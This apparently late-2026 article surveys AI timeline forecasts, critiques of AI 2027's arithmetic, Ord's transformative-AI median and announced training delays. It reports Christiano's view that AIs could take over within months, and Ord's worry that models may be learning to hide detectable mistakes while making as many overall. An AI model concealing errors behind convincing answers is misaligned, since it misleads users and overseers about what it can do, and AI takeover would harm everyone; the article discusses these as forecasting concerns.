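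Lunt thinks language models are good at recall and step-by-step logic but bad at "deep thinking", in which the unconscious mind makes useful new connections. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and then must output a word. Lunt compares this to solving a hard problem while someone wipes your memory every ten seconds and leaves you only the words you have written. Letting a model reason in writing helps, but Lunt considers it a hack.

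With a year to go, several of these predictions look poor. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis was an important breakthrough and not accidental, and METR's report describes progress speeding up. But Lunt correctly expected AI to beat many video games it had never played. The predictions about replacing researchers are still open.

Lunt's criticism of *AI 2027* has lasted better. Its authors had estimated how long people would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher by giving probabilities to four cases:

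0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 = 3.5 years

They then allowed for AI speeding up the work and reached about four months. Lunt objected that the probabilities and lengths of time were guesses, so the arithmetic made the answer look more reliable than it was. The November forecast is based on better data, but METR's 80% is also a guess.

### Superintelligence

Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They say such an AI could automate all white-collar work. This AI would be a little short of superintelligence.

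Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Ben Goertzel still gives 2029 as his date for AGI in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

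Ord's median forecast for "transformative AI" is 2038. He defines this as AI that would be capable of taking over the world and would make science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before. He chose this definition because he wants to know how long people have to make AI safe. It excludes a machine that beats people at many things but needs so much computing power that only a few copies could run.

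Besides doubting an intelligence explosion, Ord thinks current models are less reliable than they seem. He says they produce answers that users find convincing, and may be getting better at avoiding mistakes users can detect without making fewer mistakes overall. If so, people will overestimate how much AI can contribute to AI research. He also doubts that AI can decide which mathematical questions are interesting or invent a new theory, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

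Ord gave this forecast on July 2, before GPT-6 Astra, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report, so his median might be earlier now. But none of these shows that AI can choose its own research questions, so the doubt about this remains.

Ord and the AI Futures Project also disagree less than their dates suggest. Ord could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, and the group's range implies a 35% to 65% chance that AI will not beat top experts by 2028. Superintelligence by the end of 2029 is a serious possibility, but less likely than a superhuman AI researcher by then, because it requires everything the researcher can do and more.

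### Delays by choice

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Someone who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 60% on that assumption, and the chance of a slowdown that would prevent it at 25%, should put the overall chance at 45%. The group wants companies to pause, so it hopes its forecast will not come true.

Some delay has already begun. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

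The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the postponed training would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. An industry-wide pause could delay the later milestones by years. It would affect Kurzweil's bet much less, because existing models can pass short Turing tests and developers could work on longer conversations without training a larger model.
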